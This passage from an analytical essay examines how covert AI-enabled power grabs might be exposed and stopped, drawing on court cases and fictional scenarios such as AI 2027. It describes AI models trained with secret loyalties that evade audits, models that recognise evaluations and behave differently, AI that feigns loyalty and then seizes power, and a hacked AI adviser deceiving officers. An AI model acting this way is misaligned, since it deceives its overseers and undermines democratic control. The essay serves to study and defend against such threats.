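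Somebody has to create the records and store the old versions before exposure. Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving full details of every training step would probably create storage problems, and that many security measures slow down work, so companies have little incentive to adopt them. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that leading companies couldn't reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for an altered one. But it thought these companies would more likely than not be keeping tamper-proof records of all training data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because AI would help with the engineering.

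A plotting chief executive may also control the archive of old models. If the company holds the only copies, the chief executive could order their deletion on the grounds of saving money or preventing theft. Giving copies to an outside holder, such as a regulator, would make this harder, although each extra copy is another target for thieves. If no rival's AI could be used instead, the plotters might pass the point of no return when they deleted the last clean version, and nobody else would notice anything unusual.

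### The plotter's own doubts

Plotters can't verify the AI's loyalty either. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes several ways that planting a secret loyalty could go wrong. The model might learn something broader than the plotter intended, such as support for authoritarian rulers in general, and reveal itself. Ordinary training might later erase the loyalty, since companies keep updating their models after release. The essay notes that there is little evidence so far that unintended behaviour would be a serious obstacle. But Lamerton and Roger found that their test models showed the loyalty less reliably in unfamiliar situations, and a coup would be very unfamiliar.

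Testing the loyalty creates risks for the plotter. The tests might leave records, and a method that lets the plotter confirm the loyalty might let auditors find it too. Pistillo and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. This makes audits less reliable, but an AI could also obey the plotter in every rehearsal and do something else during the actual power grab.

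A long chain of models adds to the uncertainty. If each model has an 80% chance of inheriting the loyalty from the one before, a fifth-generation model has only a 41% chance of being loyal (0.8⁴). A plotter who would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding needs a better than even chance, so at 41% they should wait. However, loyal models that worked to preserve the loyalty might pass it on much more reliably.

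The AI might also betray the plotter. Davidson and colleagues warn that people could stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and that the coup might go well until the AI seized power for itself. This risk should deter a sensible plotter, but if the coup went ahead and the AI betrayed them, their opponents would have to remove an AI that nobody controlled.

Doubt about whether the AI will obey probably deters plotters most before exposure, while they can still give up and keep their freedom. After exposure, even a small chance that it will obey may seem worth taking. Plotters could also bluff. If officers saw proof that a plotter had planted a loyalty in the army's drones, they might believe the drones would obey the plotter, and some might stand aside even if later training had already erased the loyalty.

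## Courts, legislatures and legal recognition

Proof of a plot leaves many officials wondering whose orders to follow. Suppose evidence emerges that a president has secretly made the army's drones loyal to the president personally. The legislature votes to suspend the president, who calls the vote illegal. Two people now claim to command the army, two finance ministers are giving orders to the central bank, and the police have warrants for the leaders of both sides. A court can settle which of these orders are lawful, but it has no soldiers to enforce its ruling. The ruling works only through people who are willing to obey the lawful authority and need to know who that is.

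Suppose 100 people hold the key posts. Of these, 20 will always follow the president, 20 will always resist, and 60 will obey whoever the courts say is in charge. If the courts rule against the president, 80 people will oppose the president and 20 will not. But if AI systems that obey only the president have replaced 50 of the 60, the same ruling leaves 30 people opposing a president who has the support of 20 people and 50 AI systems. AI systems trained to obey court rulings would restore the original balance, provided they could tell a real ruling from a forged one.

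Legal recognition also matters to banks and foreign suppliers. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered who could speak for Venezuela's central bank, which had nearly $2 billion of gold at the Bank of England. Nicolás Maduro controlled Venezuela's army and ministries, but Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president. The court held that British judges had to accept that recognition, and Maduro did not get the gold. A plotter who needed to buy chips or rent data centres abroad could face the same obstacle.

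### How plotters neutralise a court

Packing a court means filling it with loyal judges, usually by adding seats or forcing sitting judges out. Leaving seats empty can work almost as well if the court needs a minimum number of votes to rule. Packing is slow to undo because judges have long terms and strong protection against dismissal. A new government that ignores those protections weakens them for the next court too.

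A legislature can also take away a court's jurisdiction, its power to hear certain kinds of case. In November 2010, after Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament barred the court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget. A later legislature can restore jurisdiction with a single law, although by then the government may have spent years acting under laws that nobody could challenge.

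Defiance means ignoring a ruling. In March 2016 the Polish government refused to publish a judgment of the country's Constitutional Tribunal, so that officials could treat it as having no legal effect. Defiance can last as long as the defiant side controls the police, or end in a day if the people carrying it out change their minds.

Plotters can delay a court case without loyal judges and without openly breaking the law. Their lawyers can appeal every order, claim that documents are secret and ask for more time to produce them. A later ruling can correct almost anything else, but it can't restore the lost time. If a plot needs 20 weeks and the court rules against the plotters in week 21, they have already got everything they wanted from the legal system.

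### South Korea, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 an opposition politician, Kim Min-seok, began warning that President Yoon Suk Yeol was preparing to declare martial law. Kim had suspicions but no proof, and the government dismissed his warning as a conspiracy theory. Yoon exposed the plan himself when he declared martial law on television at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December. The army chief, as martial law commander, then issued a decree banning all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly.

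South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demand it. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) describes this power as a safeguard in the 1987 constitution. It had never been tested in this way before the 2024 declaration, because the country's previous martial law was 45 years earlier. The Assembly could use the power without the courts, whose powers the constitution lets a president restrict under martial law, but at least 151 members had to get into the building to vote.

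Police had surrounded the Assembly, and the first special forces helicopters landed there at about 11.48 p.m. Members climbed the fences while their staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The cabinet lifted martial law at about 4.30 a.m., six hours after it began.

If the soldiers had kept out 40 of those 190 members, the motion would have fallen one vote short of passing. Yoon had ordered commanders to stop the vote, but many soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders. The Constitutional Court later credited the Assembly's success to them and to the protesters outside. The vote also gave hesitant officers a legal reason to withdraw.

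Removing Yoon took much longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and on 7 December only 195 members took part because most of Yoon's party boycotted. A second attempt on 14 December passed with 204 votes, which suspended Yoon's powers that day. The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him permanently.

Only six of the court's nine seats were filled, and removal needed six votes, so a single dissent would have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint three judges whom the Assembly had chosen. The Assembly impeached Han too, on 27 December, and his replacement appointed two of the three. With eight judges sitting, three dissents would be needed to keep Yoon in office. The court reinstated Han in March, but four judges found his refusal unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister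 Han as acting president* (2025). The third seat stayed empty until after Yoon's removal, even though the court had ruled in February that leaving it empty violated the Assembly's rights.

Investigators also had trouble arresting Yoon, although they had a valid court warrant both times they tried. On 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked their way at his residence, and they left after several hours. On 15 January they came back with a far larger police force, most of the guards stood aside, and they arrested him.

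On 4 April the Constitutional Court removed Yoon by eight votes to none. It first ruled that judges could review a declaration of martial law, according to The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes after the decision, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court upholds impeachment of President Yoon* recounts. Yoon's rival Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election on 3 June.

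The criminal courts took longer still. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of Yoon's cases to reach it (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon had called 11 cabinet members to his office just before the declaration, apparently to inform rather than consult them, and had left out nine others or told them too late. He had also falsified the official proclamation to hide this, later destroyed it, and used his guards to resist arrest. He had separately received a life sentence for rebellion, which he was appealing in July. Other courts sentenced the army chief to 10 years and the head of military counterintelligence to 18 for their parts in the insurrection.

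The Assembly stopped the seizure within hours, and the courts then prevented Yoon from trying again. If a hidden AI plot had reached the same stage, with machines guarding the fences, the Assembly might never have met, and the judges would then have had no chance to help.

### When courts accept an illegal seizure

Courts have sometimes had to decide when an illegal seizure of power has become final. Many have started from the work of the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen. He argued that every law takes its validity from a higher one, up to the constitution, which lawyers have to assume people ought to obey. He called this assumption the basic norm. Under his principle of effectiveness, this assumption makes sense only while people generally obey the legal system built on it. If revolutionaries overthrow the constitution and people start obeying them, a new legal order has replaced the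 old one, but if the revolution fails, the same acts are treason.

Pakistan's Supreme Court applied this idea in *State v Dosso* in 1958. On 7 October President Iskander Mirza had abolished the constitution and declared martial law. The case involved a man whom a council of elders had convicted under a special regulation. A lower court had found the regulation unconstitutional, so the state's appeal depended on whether the constitution still existed. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that Mirza's revolution had succeeded and that his orders were now the law. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the court heard the case on the sixth day after the coup, and General Ayub Khan removed Mirza the day after the judgment.

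Six days is far too short to tell whether a new regime will last, as Mirza's fall confirmed. *Dosso* also created a bad incentive. The Rhodesian judge John Fieldsend later warned that nothing encourages instability more than plotters knowing that judges will support them if they succeed. Kelsen's theory explains when a legal order exists. It doesn't require judges to support a usurper, and their decision to cooperate helps make the new order effective.

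The court rejected *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab* in 1972. It held that General Yahya Khan, who had taken over from Ayub in 1969, was a usurper. The judges could say this safely because Yahya had already fallen, after losing a war with India. The court accepted the coups of 1977 and 1999 while the generals who led them were still in power, this time on the grounds of "necessity", the doctrine that an emergency can justify breaking the constitution. Munir and Mahmood (2019) trace a line of such rulings back to the 1950s.

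The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for many Commonwealth countries, took a stricter view in 1968. Ian Smith's government in Southern Rhodesia had illegally declared independence from Britain in 1965. The Privy Council refused to treat it as lawful because Britain was still trying to regain control and nobody could be sure whether it would succeed. This test is close to asking whether opponents can still undo a seizure, which is part of the definition of the point of no return. But Smith's government ignored the ruling and held power for about another decade.

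### The Prasad test

The most detailed test comes from *Republic of Fiji v Prasad*, which the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) calls a landmark case on how courts treat coups. In May 2000 armed men led by George Speight took Fiji's prime minister and other members of parliament hostage. The head of the military, Frank Bainimarama, took control, announced that the 1997 constitution no longer applied, and later installed an interim civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, an ordinary citizen, sued to have the constitution upheld and won. The interim government appealed.

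On 1 March 2001 the Court of Appeal ruled for Prasad. It accepted that necessity would have allowed Bainimarama to do whatever was needed to free the hostages and restore order, even outside the constitution. But necessity is temporary and could not justify abolishing the constitution. The interim government could therefore be lawful only if it had established a new legal order. The judges had no doubt that it was in control, according to their spoken summary in the NZ Herald, but they asked whether the people had truly accepted it.

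The table applies the elements of the court's test to a takeover in which a chief executive secretly controls a government through its AI systems.

| What the court considers | Fiji in March 2001 | A hidden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The new rulers must prove their case, to a high standard | Nearly all their witnesses were officials | The plotter hasn't admitted to ruling, so has proved nothing |
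| They run the administration and have no rival | They ran it, but the elected government was ready to return | The elected government is still in office and becomes a rival once it learns the truth |
| A rival counts even if it doesn't use force | The ousted coalition claimed at least 44 of 71 seats | A legislature that demands its powers back would be enough |
| People obey the new rulers | Most carried on with daily life | People obey, but think they are obeying their elected government |
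| They obey because they accept the regime, not out of fear | Thirteen organisations gave evidence against it, and emergency rules restricted protest | Nobody can accept a ruler they don't know about |
| How long the rulers have been in control | About seven months | Years in secret would show nothing about acceptance |
| Whether there have been elections | None | There may have been several, but voters didn't know who really governed |
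| Judges assess the facts on the day of the hearing | The constitution had survived | Acceptance can begin only after exposure |

A hidden takeover therefore fails the test, however long it has lasted. The Fijian judges gave little weight to the continued work of tax and land officials, because people carry on with ordinary life under almost any government. Public obedience would be even weaker evidence if nobody knew there was anything to object to.

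Other courts have required less. In Lesotho, a chief justice held that a revolutionary government is lawful if it is firmly established, faces no rival government, and most people generally behave as it requires. A hidden ruler might appear to meet all three conditions on the day before exposure. A court that used this test might reveal the takeover to the public and recognise it as lawful in the same judgment. A legislature that began to resist immediately would probably prevent this.

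Even the stricter test has a weakness, because judges look at the facts on the day of the hearing. An exposed plotter could use AI-written propaganda to win support, hold a referendum and delay the case until the votes were counted. The judges would then have to decide whether people had freely accepted the plotter or had been manipulated into it. In Fiji, judges relied on affidavits from trade unions, religious groups and women's organisations, but a plotter could submit large numbers of fake affidavits.

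Plotters might also plead necessity, perhaps by arguing that only they could prevent an AI catastrophe. The conditions that the Court of Appeal quoted from an earlier case in Grenada would make this plea difficult. There must be no other reasonable course of action, the measures must do no more than the emergency requires, and they must not be intended solely to strengthen the new regime. Secretly making the army's AI loyal to one person would almost certainly fail this test.

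If a court finds the takeover unlawful, it also has to decide which of the government's acts since then remain valid. *Prasad* adopted a rule that upholds acts needed for the ordinary running of the state, as long as they don't violate citizens' constitutional rights or directly help the usurper. Pensions and marriages would remain valid, but an order giving the plotter control of the army's software would not. Upholding routine acts would make exposure of the takeover less disruptive, which might make officials more willing to respond to it.

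The interim government that lost in *Prasad* was unusually cooperative. It had brought the appeal itself and promised to work for a return to constitutional rule if it lost. Even so, the ousted prime minister never got his job back. The president dissolved parliament, and the interim prime minister won the election that followed. Bainimarama staged another coup in 2006. The Court of Appeal ruled on 9 April 2009 that his government was unlawful, and the next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge.

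### Gradual capture in Hungary and Poland

An elected government can take over the courts so gradually that there is no obvious moment to resist, whereas a coup forces judges to choose sides quickly. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. It increased the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones. It also cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200 judges. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the lower retirement age in November 2012, but by then other people had their jobs, and many of the dismissed judges took compensation instead of returning.

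Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar after 16 years in power. Many of Orbán's appointees remained in office, including the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz lawmakers had elected in 2024, and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, who had been Orbán's chief prosecutor. Magyar gained control of parliament and the ministries, but not of the offices that could obstruct them.

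Magyar's government published a constitutional amendment to remove Sulyok on 22 June. Under the plan, judges would decide on the heads of the supreme court and the judicial office, and an age limit would be used to remove members of the Constitutional Court (Serdült, *Itt az alaptörvény-módosítás, mellyel Sulyok Tamást eltávolítaná a kormány*, 2026). It was unclear what would happen to other appointees whom Magyar had told to resign. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Sulyok signed it, saying that he had no choice, and stepped down (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

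Hungary's new government used some of Orbán's methods, including an age limit for judges and a constitutional change aimed at particular people. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) argues that removing Sulyok and Polt is necessary for the rule of law but dangerous. If every new government with two thirds of the seats replaces the top judges, a future leader like Orbán will find it easier to do the same.

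Poland's new government, elected in October 2023, had a smaller majority and achieved much less. The Law and Justice party had won power in 2015. It put its own judges in three Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled, and in 2017 it gave parliament control over most seats on the council that nominates judges. The council then nominated more than 2,000 judges. Law and Justice lost its majority in the 2023 election, but the presidents before and after the 2025 election were both its allies and could veto new laws. Overriding a veto takes three fifths of the votes, or 276 if all 460 members take part, and the governing coalition had won only 248 seats.

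The new Polish government quickly changed the management of public television and appointed a new justice minister, but it could not easily replace the Tribunal or settle the status of the judges whom the council had nominated. Dismissing them all would have cast doubt on their judgments, including divorces and criminal convictions. In 2024 the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings because it regarded the body as unlawfully composed. It had good legal grounds, but Law and Justice had done the same in 2016.

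Both governments passed their laws in public, so neither case was a covert power grab, and exposure could add little. Both ruling parties still held elections they could lose, and opponents undid part of the damage by winning them. A covert plotter could benefit from a captured court without having caused the capture. If a previous government has packed the top court for ordinary partisan reasons, judges may be slow to rule against the leader who appointed them, even when they see proof of something much worse.

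AI could also make capture less visible. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI systems might replace many of the government and Supreme Court staff who would otherwise oppose a power grab, and that these systems might have no good way to report wrongdoing. A court could then keep all its judges and its full jurisdiction while someone else controlled the AI systems that chose which filings were urgent and summarised the evidence. An important case could reach the judges too late even if all of them were loyal.

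### Legal remedies against AI companies

A company's chief executive cannot pack the courts but can benefit from their slowness. Davidson and colleagues doubt that existing law would stop an AI company from building up enough industrial power to threaten the state. Complex antitrust suits often take many years, and new legislation can too. In the United States, a monopoly is legal unless the company behaves anti-competitively, and a law aimed at one company would face court challenges. The chief executive could hide assets in subsidiaries or allies' companies, and could lobby for delay, which is usually easier than getting a new policy adopted.

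The US case against Google over its search monopoly shows how slowly courts can move. The government sued in October 2020, and two months later the judge scheduled the trial for September 2023. He ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, without breaking up the company. In Davidson's scenario, an AI company would make three years' worth of AI progress in four months, before the two sides in such a case had finished exchanging documents.

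To stop a coup, a government would use emergency powers rather than an antitrust suit. Those powers can work in days, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Courts can also act quickly. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Police could use those weeks to secure the company's data centres while the court examined the evidence.

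The way regulators take over failing banks is a better model for government intervention in AI companies than antitrust is. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and it reopened under their control the following Monday with most of its staff. They could do this because the law already defined when they could take over a bank, and they had access to its records and staff who had done it before. A government could make similar preparations for AI companies.

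The table compares these response times with the earlier worked example, in which a plot needs 20 weeks and working in the open doesn't speed it up. The comparison assumes that exposure starts each legal process and that the final step stops the plot.

| Legal action | Time taken | Last week in which exposure would help |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Assembly votes to end martial law | 2.5 hours | 20.0 |
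| US regulators close Silicon Valley Bank | 1 day | 19.9 |
| South Korea's Assembly suspends the president | 11 days | 18.4 |
| South Korea's Constitutional Court removes the president | 122 days | 2.6 |
| US court decides on remedies against Google | 4 years 10 months | Never |
| AT&T splits up after a US antitrust suit | 9 years | Never |

South Korea suspended its president 16 weeks before removing him. That gap matters most when the plotter is the head of government. In the United States, a president impeached by the House of Representatives keeps full powers until the Senate convicts. In either country, the final judgment may take months without much danger, as long as the accused can't use the office in the meantime.

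Emergency powers have a serious drawback as a reply to Davidson and colleagues, because the person who holds them may be the plotter. Yoon used them to attack the Assembly, and Davidson and colleagues describe a fictional executive coup that also relies on them. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two would reduce this risk, though it would give a chief executive's lawyers a chance to cause delay.

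The time it takes to cancel an emergency power is therefore as important as the time it takes to use it. South Korea's Assembly needed 151 votes to cancel martial law and did not need anyone's signature. In the United States, Congress can end a national emergency by passing a resolution in both houses, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house. In March 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House failed to override the veto, and the emergency continued.

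## Where published scenarios put the finish line

Researchers worried about AI power grabs have written several fictional accounts of how one might unfold. These stories aren't evidence that anything similar will happen, but the events in each one happen in a specific order. A reader can therefore identify what the plotters are hiding, who could still act if told, what removes that ability to act, and how long before the open seizure it is lost.

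### The chief executive who never needs a coup

The most detailed account is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), an AI Futures Project story in which a chief executive's AI defeats his rivals' audits. He runs OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to six months ahead of its competitors. The story takes its dates from *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the same group, also written as fiction. By July 2027 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that outperform any human, and its model Agent-3 does most of its software research. The chief executive expects the government to realise soon how much is at stake, and he fears it will nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use the AI for its own political ends. In August he orders Agent-3 to make the next model, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him.

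Before the end of 2027, the president creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives to make OpenBrain's decisions by vote. The chief executive loses his special access, but Agent-4 already serves him and builds the same loyalty into its successor, Agent-5. In early 2028, Agent-5 and the committee it advises persuade the president to combine America's AI computing power in a single project. The project runs on Agent-5, and the rivals find nothing when they audit it.

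Late in 2028, Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the army's suppliers. A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with loyalists, until foreign diplomats negotiate with him first and hold a ceremony with the president afterwards. He could probably stage a military coup by then, but he doesn't need to.

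The AI Futures Project describes the chief executive as in "an essentially winning position" by August 2027. If this meant that exposure could no longer stop him, the date would be several months too early. OpenBrain still has human security and alignment staff in August, and Agent-4 is only about to come into use, so the company could scrap it and go back to an earlier model. Rivals are close enough behind to supply a substitute. The government doesn't know about the plot but is already about to take away many of the chief executive's powers, and it could do much more with proof of the corrupted training.

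The phrase makes better sense as a forecast that the chief executive will probably win. Suppose that in August there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever find proof of the plot, that proof would stop it 80% of the time, and that nothing else can stop it. The plot then has a 92% chance of success, which most people would call a winning position, because nobody is likely to find the proof. But exposure in August would raise the chance of stopping the plot from 8% to 80%, so the point of no return is still some way off.

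In AI 2027, the point of no return probably comes during 2028. OpenBrain's rivals are three to six months behind, so in January 2028 they are about where it was between July and October 2027, and are examining Agent-5 with something like Agent-3 or Agent-4. Once the country's computing power is combined, the other American projects no longer have the machines to replace OpenBrain. Officials consider it unthinkable to stop using the best AI while they are racing China. Authentic training records might still persuade them to stop early in the year, when they could shut down the data centres without shutting down much of the economy. By December, Agent-5 has been at work in factories, ministries and social media companies for months, and the weapons software it wrote contains hidden flaws.

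The story has no open seizure of power, so the closest event to measure from is the election of the chief executive's ally in November 2028. That election might come a few weeks to ten months after the point at which exposing the plot would no longer stop it.

The AI Futures Project suggests that a chief executive could carry out such a takeover without giving a model a secret loyalty, by leaving the written rules for its behaviour vague about whom it ultimately serves. Employees who noticed might be loyal to the chief executive or feel too weak to object. Exposure would then have to reach people outside the company, who would see an ambiguous document instead of proof of sabotage.

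### How plausible readers found it

Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems don't seize power for themselves. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely would therefore lower the range to between 1.2% and 12%. The estimate covers only a lone chief executive, and the members think the chance is higher if small groups are included.

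The story also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension, since a company that can't check an AI's goals may not know whether it has instilled the right ones. It adds that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic about the first assumption. If making AI safe required a slowdown led by the government, the group would consider a chief executive's takeover less likely, because officials would be watching the company closely.

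In the comments on the story, one reader doubted that Agent-5 could put the chief executive in power by slightly favouring him on social media and quietly sabotaging his opponents. The reader guessed that such methods could multiply his odds by ten at most, which would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, but a 10% chance to about 53%. The objection therefore depends on the chief executive's starting position, which the reader thought was weak. The reader also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-China candidate in power by adjusting what its users saw, and expected the losers of such a large shift to notice that something was wrong.

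The same reader found the story more plausible after learning that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as vastly rather than somewhat better than people at politics. Others replied that Agent-5 is millions of copies acting together, so each copy needn't be a political genius, and that the chief executive starts out rich and prominent. Another commenter pointed out that research on nudging large groups of people doesn't show that an AI could get specific individuals to do specific things.

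These doubts concern the events of 2028 more than the corrupted training of 2027. If subtle persuasion doesn't work, Agent-5 has to manipulate people more openly, which gives opponents new evidence, or the chief executive has to use the flaws in the army's weapons, which don't exist until late in the year. Either change would probably add several months during which exposure could still stop the power grab.

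### Robot soldiers and a private drone army

Davidson and colleagues wrote five scenarios, each about a paragraph long. The scenarios include almost no dates, so readers have to infer the timing from the order of events.

In the first scenario, the US government centralises advanced AI development in 2030 and appoints Nathan Reeves to run the project. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he orders the systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because nobody else has AI as good as his. The army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

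Davidson and colleagues warn that the crucial time to prevent secret loyalties may come long before the army buys anything. By the time of the purchase, the developer's own AI may already be disloyal and could work hard to get the weapons through the army's tests. But proof that already existed would still be useful, even if new tests were hopeless. If one of the researchers Reeves dismissed had kept records of his orders, the army could still cancel its purchases a month before delivery, and the president could dismiss Reeves.

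Exposure can no longer stop Reeves once his machines can defeat or paralyse the rest of the army, especially if the army's orders also travel over his networks. He can then wait as long as he likes, possibly months or years, before acting. As in the OpenBrain story, the last good chance to find proof comes well before exposure stops working.

The second scenario also begins with a government centralising AI development. Only a small group of senior officials, including the president, are allowed to use the most advanced hacking tools. The army replaces more and more of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president's plans, he hacks many of the robots at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature.

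This plot could be extremely short. If the president already has the tools and needs only a day to use them, while the army needs two weeks to disconnect its robots, then under the breakout rule, even exposing the plot on its first day would be too late. The officials who share the president's access might still stop him by refusing to help or by locking him out. Everyone else would have to act before he has a plan. The legislature could, for example, require two people from different institutions to authorise the tools' use.

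The president would have more to hide if he had to search for security flaws in advance. The search might take weeks, and if engineers found evidence of the flaws he had discovered, they could start repairing the robots. But he could attack as soon as he learned of the repairs, using whatever flaws remained. The engineers would therefore need to work in secret or first cut the most dangerous robots off from the network.

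In the third scenario, a company automates its AI research and then nearly everything else. It replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders his robots to make tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state.

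Nearly all of this happens in public. The only secret is the order to make the drones, and the company has no employees left to report it. The government still has an army, but it might have only days or weeks to discover the drones, decide what to do and reach the factories. Davidson and colleagues think it would be riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build a secret army from the start. An ordinary industrial empire attracts less suspicion, and its owner can switch it to making weapons when somebody challenges the company.

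They compare this with Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution helped it conquer other countries. But British industry belonged to thousands of firms and needed human workers, so no single owner could have turned all of it against Parliament. In the scenario, one person can redirect the whole industrial base, and the break-up gives him a reason to do it. Announcing the case months in advance would give him time to prepare. A government that secured the factories first would have a better chance of stopping him, but it might have to act before he had broken any law.

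### Coups that need no robots

The other two scenarios by Davidson and colleagues would work even with human soldiers. In the executive coup, a head of state puts advanced AI under a new agency and keeps a huge AI workforce for his own use. He uses it to help his party win landslide victories, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He also stages a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, which people blame on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he influences public opinion so much that he can dissolve the legislature and install his own governing body without serious opposition.

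Exposure might achieve little at the start of this plot, since many voters wouldn't regard clever AI-assisted campaigning as a crime. It could become much more valuable when he stages the attack, because proof that he had attacked his own country might turn judges, legislators and even his own party against him within days. Its value would then fall as he used his emergency powers to silence opponents and persuade the public that the evidence was fake. If he took a year to do this before dissolving the legislature, exposure would be useful mostly at the start of that year.

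In the officers' coup, the army is still mostly human but relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply AI advisers, but most officers use the same one because it is the best. During a crisis abroad, some senior officers become convinced that the civilian government will ruin the country's security. A few of them, who have clearance to use advanced hacking tools, break into the AI adviser and make it tell everyone in the army at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy key buildings and set up an interim government, and the rest of the army doesn't resist.

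This resembles the old coup tactic of announcing victory on the radio, except that each officer hears the news from a trusted adviser. The officer in the earlier example would join any coup with more than a 52.5% chance of success. That officer might have estimated the chance at 30% until the AI adviser put it at 90%. Proof of the hack would bring the estimate back towards 30%, and the officer would resist.

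Exposure could therefore still work after the seizure, as it did in Venezuela in 2002, when it came out that President Chávez had not resigned. It might have to happen within hours or days, because officers who have obeyed the new government for a week have their own reasons to want that government to survive. The proof would also have to reach them by a route the plotters don't control. If officers asked the hacked adviser whether the evidence was genuine, it could tell them the evidence was forged.

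The officers' coup needs the least new military hardware of the five scenarios by Davidson and colleagues. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude in early 2026 shows that an army can come to depend on one AI without planning to. But an AI adviser could mislead a whole army about a coup only if officers trusted it much more than they trusted Claude.

### Stories without a seizure

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems that no human controls take over. In the other, the slowdown ending, the US government partly nationalises AI "before the point of no return", as the AI Futures Project puts it, and the chief executive becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. The group doesn't present this ending as wholly happy, because the committee still has extreme power.

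In this ending, the president also uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the rival projects and give their computing power to OpenBrain. He does the same in the chief executive's story, where this removes the last independent competitors of a secretly loyal AI. The committee's members can't easily tell which situation they are in. They may have voting rights over a company whose AI already works for somebody else, and even if it doesn't, one of them could still try to plant a secret loyalty later. In the chief executive's story, some members do consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

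The 80,000 Hours story about Apex, the company whose technology supplies the government's economic forecasts, also has no seizure of power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described how such a country might work. Elections would continue, and the candidate who offered the most attractive material benefits would win. People would go along because they were getting rich. A handful of people would decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else read and believed.

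Voters, the president and Congress would keep their legal powers in such a country, so they could in principle act at any time on proof that somebody had skewed the forecasts. But the government would struggle to make decisions without the AI, and a prosperous public might not want to risk letting it try. Exposure could therefore lose its value gradually, with no event to mark when that happened.

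Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, contrasts these gradual changes with deliberate grabs for power. If power drifts to a few people without anyone plotting for it, there is no covert AI power grab and no secret to expose. Davidson and colleagues mention a version where a company outgrows the rest of the country for long enough to buy most of the country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If a company that earned 1% doubled its income relative to everyone else's each year, it would pass half of the world's income in the seventh year. Everybody could see this happening, and opponents would have years to tax the company or break it up.

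### The scenarios compared

The intervals in the last column are rough, especially for the five scenarios by Davidson and colleagues, which have almost no dates.

| Scenario | What is hidden | Who could still act if told | What closes that option | How long before the open seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's chief executive | A loyalty trained into Agent-4 and its successors | Staff, rivals and government, until some time in 2028 | A single national project, then dependence on Agent-5 | No open seizure; weeks to ten months before his ally's election |
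| Head of the national AI project | A loyalty built into weapons and networks | The president, the army, former researchers | Delivery of enough machines to defeat or paralyse the army | Months or years |
| President who hacks the army | The plan and the flaws in the robots' software | Officials with the same access; the army, if it has time | Robots in service while the president has the tools to hack them | Possibly the plot's whole length |
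| Company facing a break-up | The order to make drones | The government and its army | Factories that can switch quickly to weapons | Days or weeks |
| Executive coup | The AI's role and the source of the cyberattack | Courts, legislature, party and voters | Emergency powers and control of public opinion | Months or longer |
| Officers' coup | The hacking of the army's AI adviser | The rest of the army | Officers commit themselves to the new government | Exposure can still work for hours or days afterwards |
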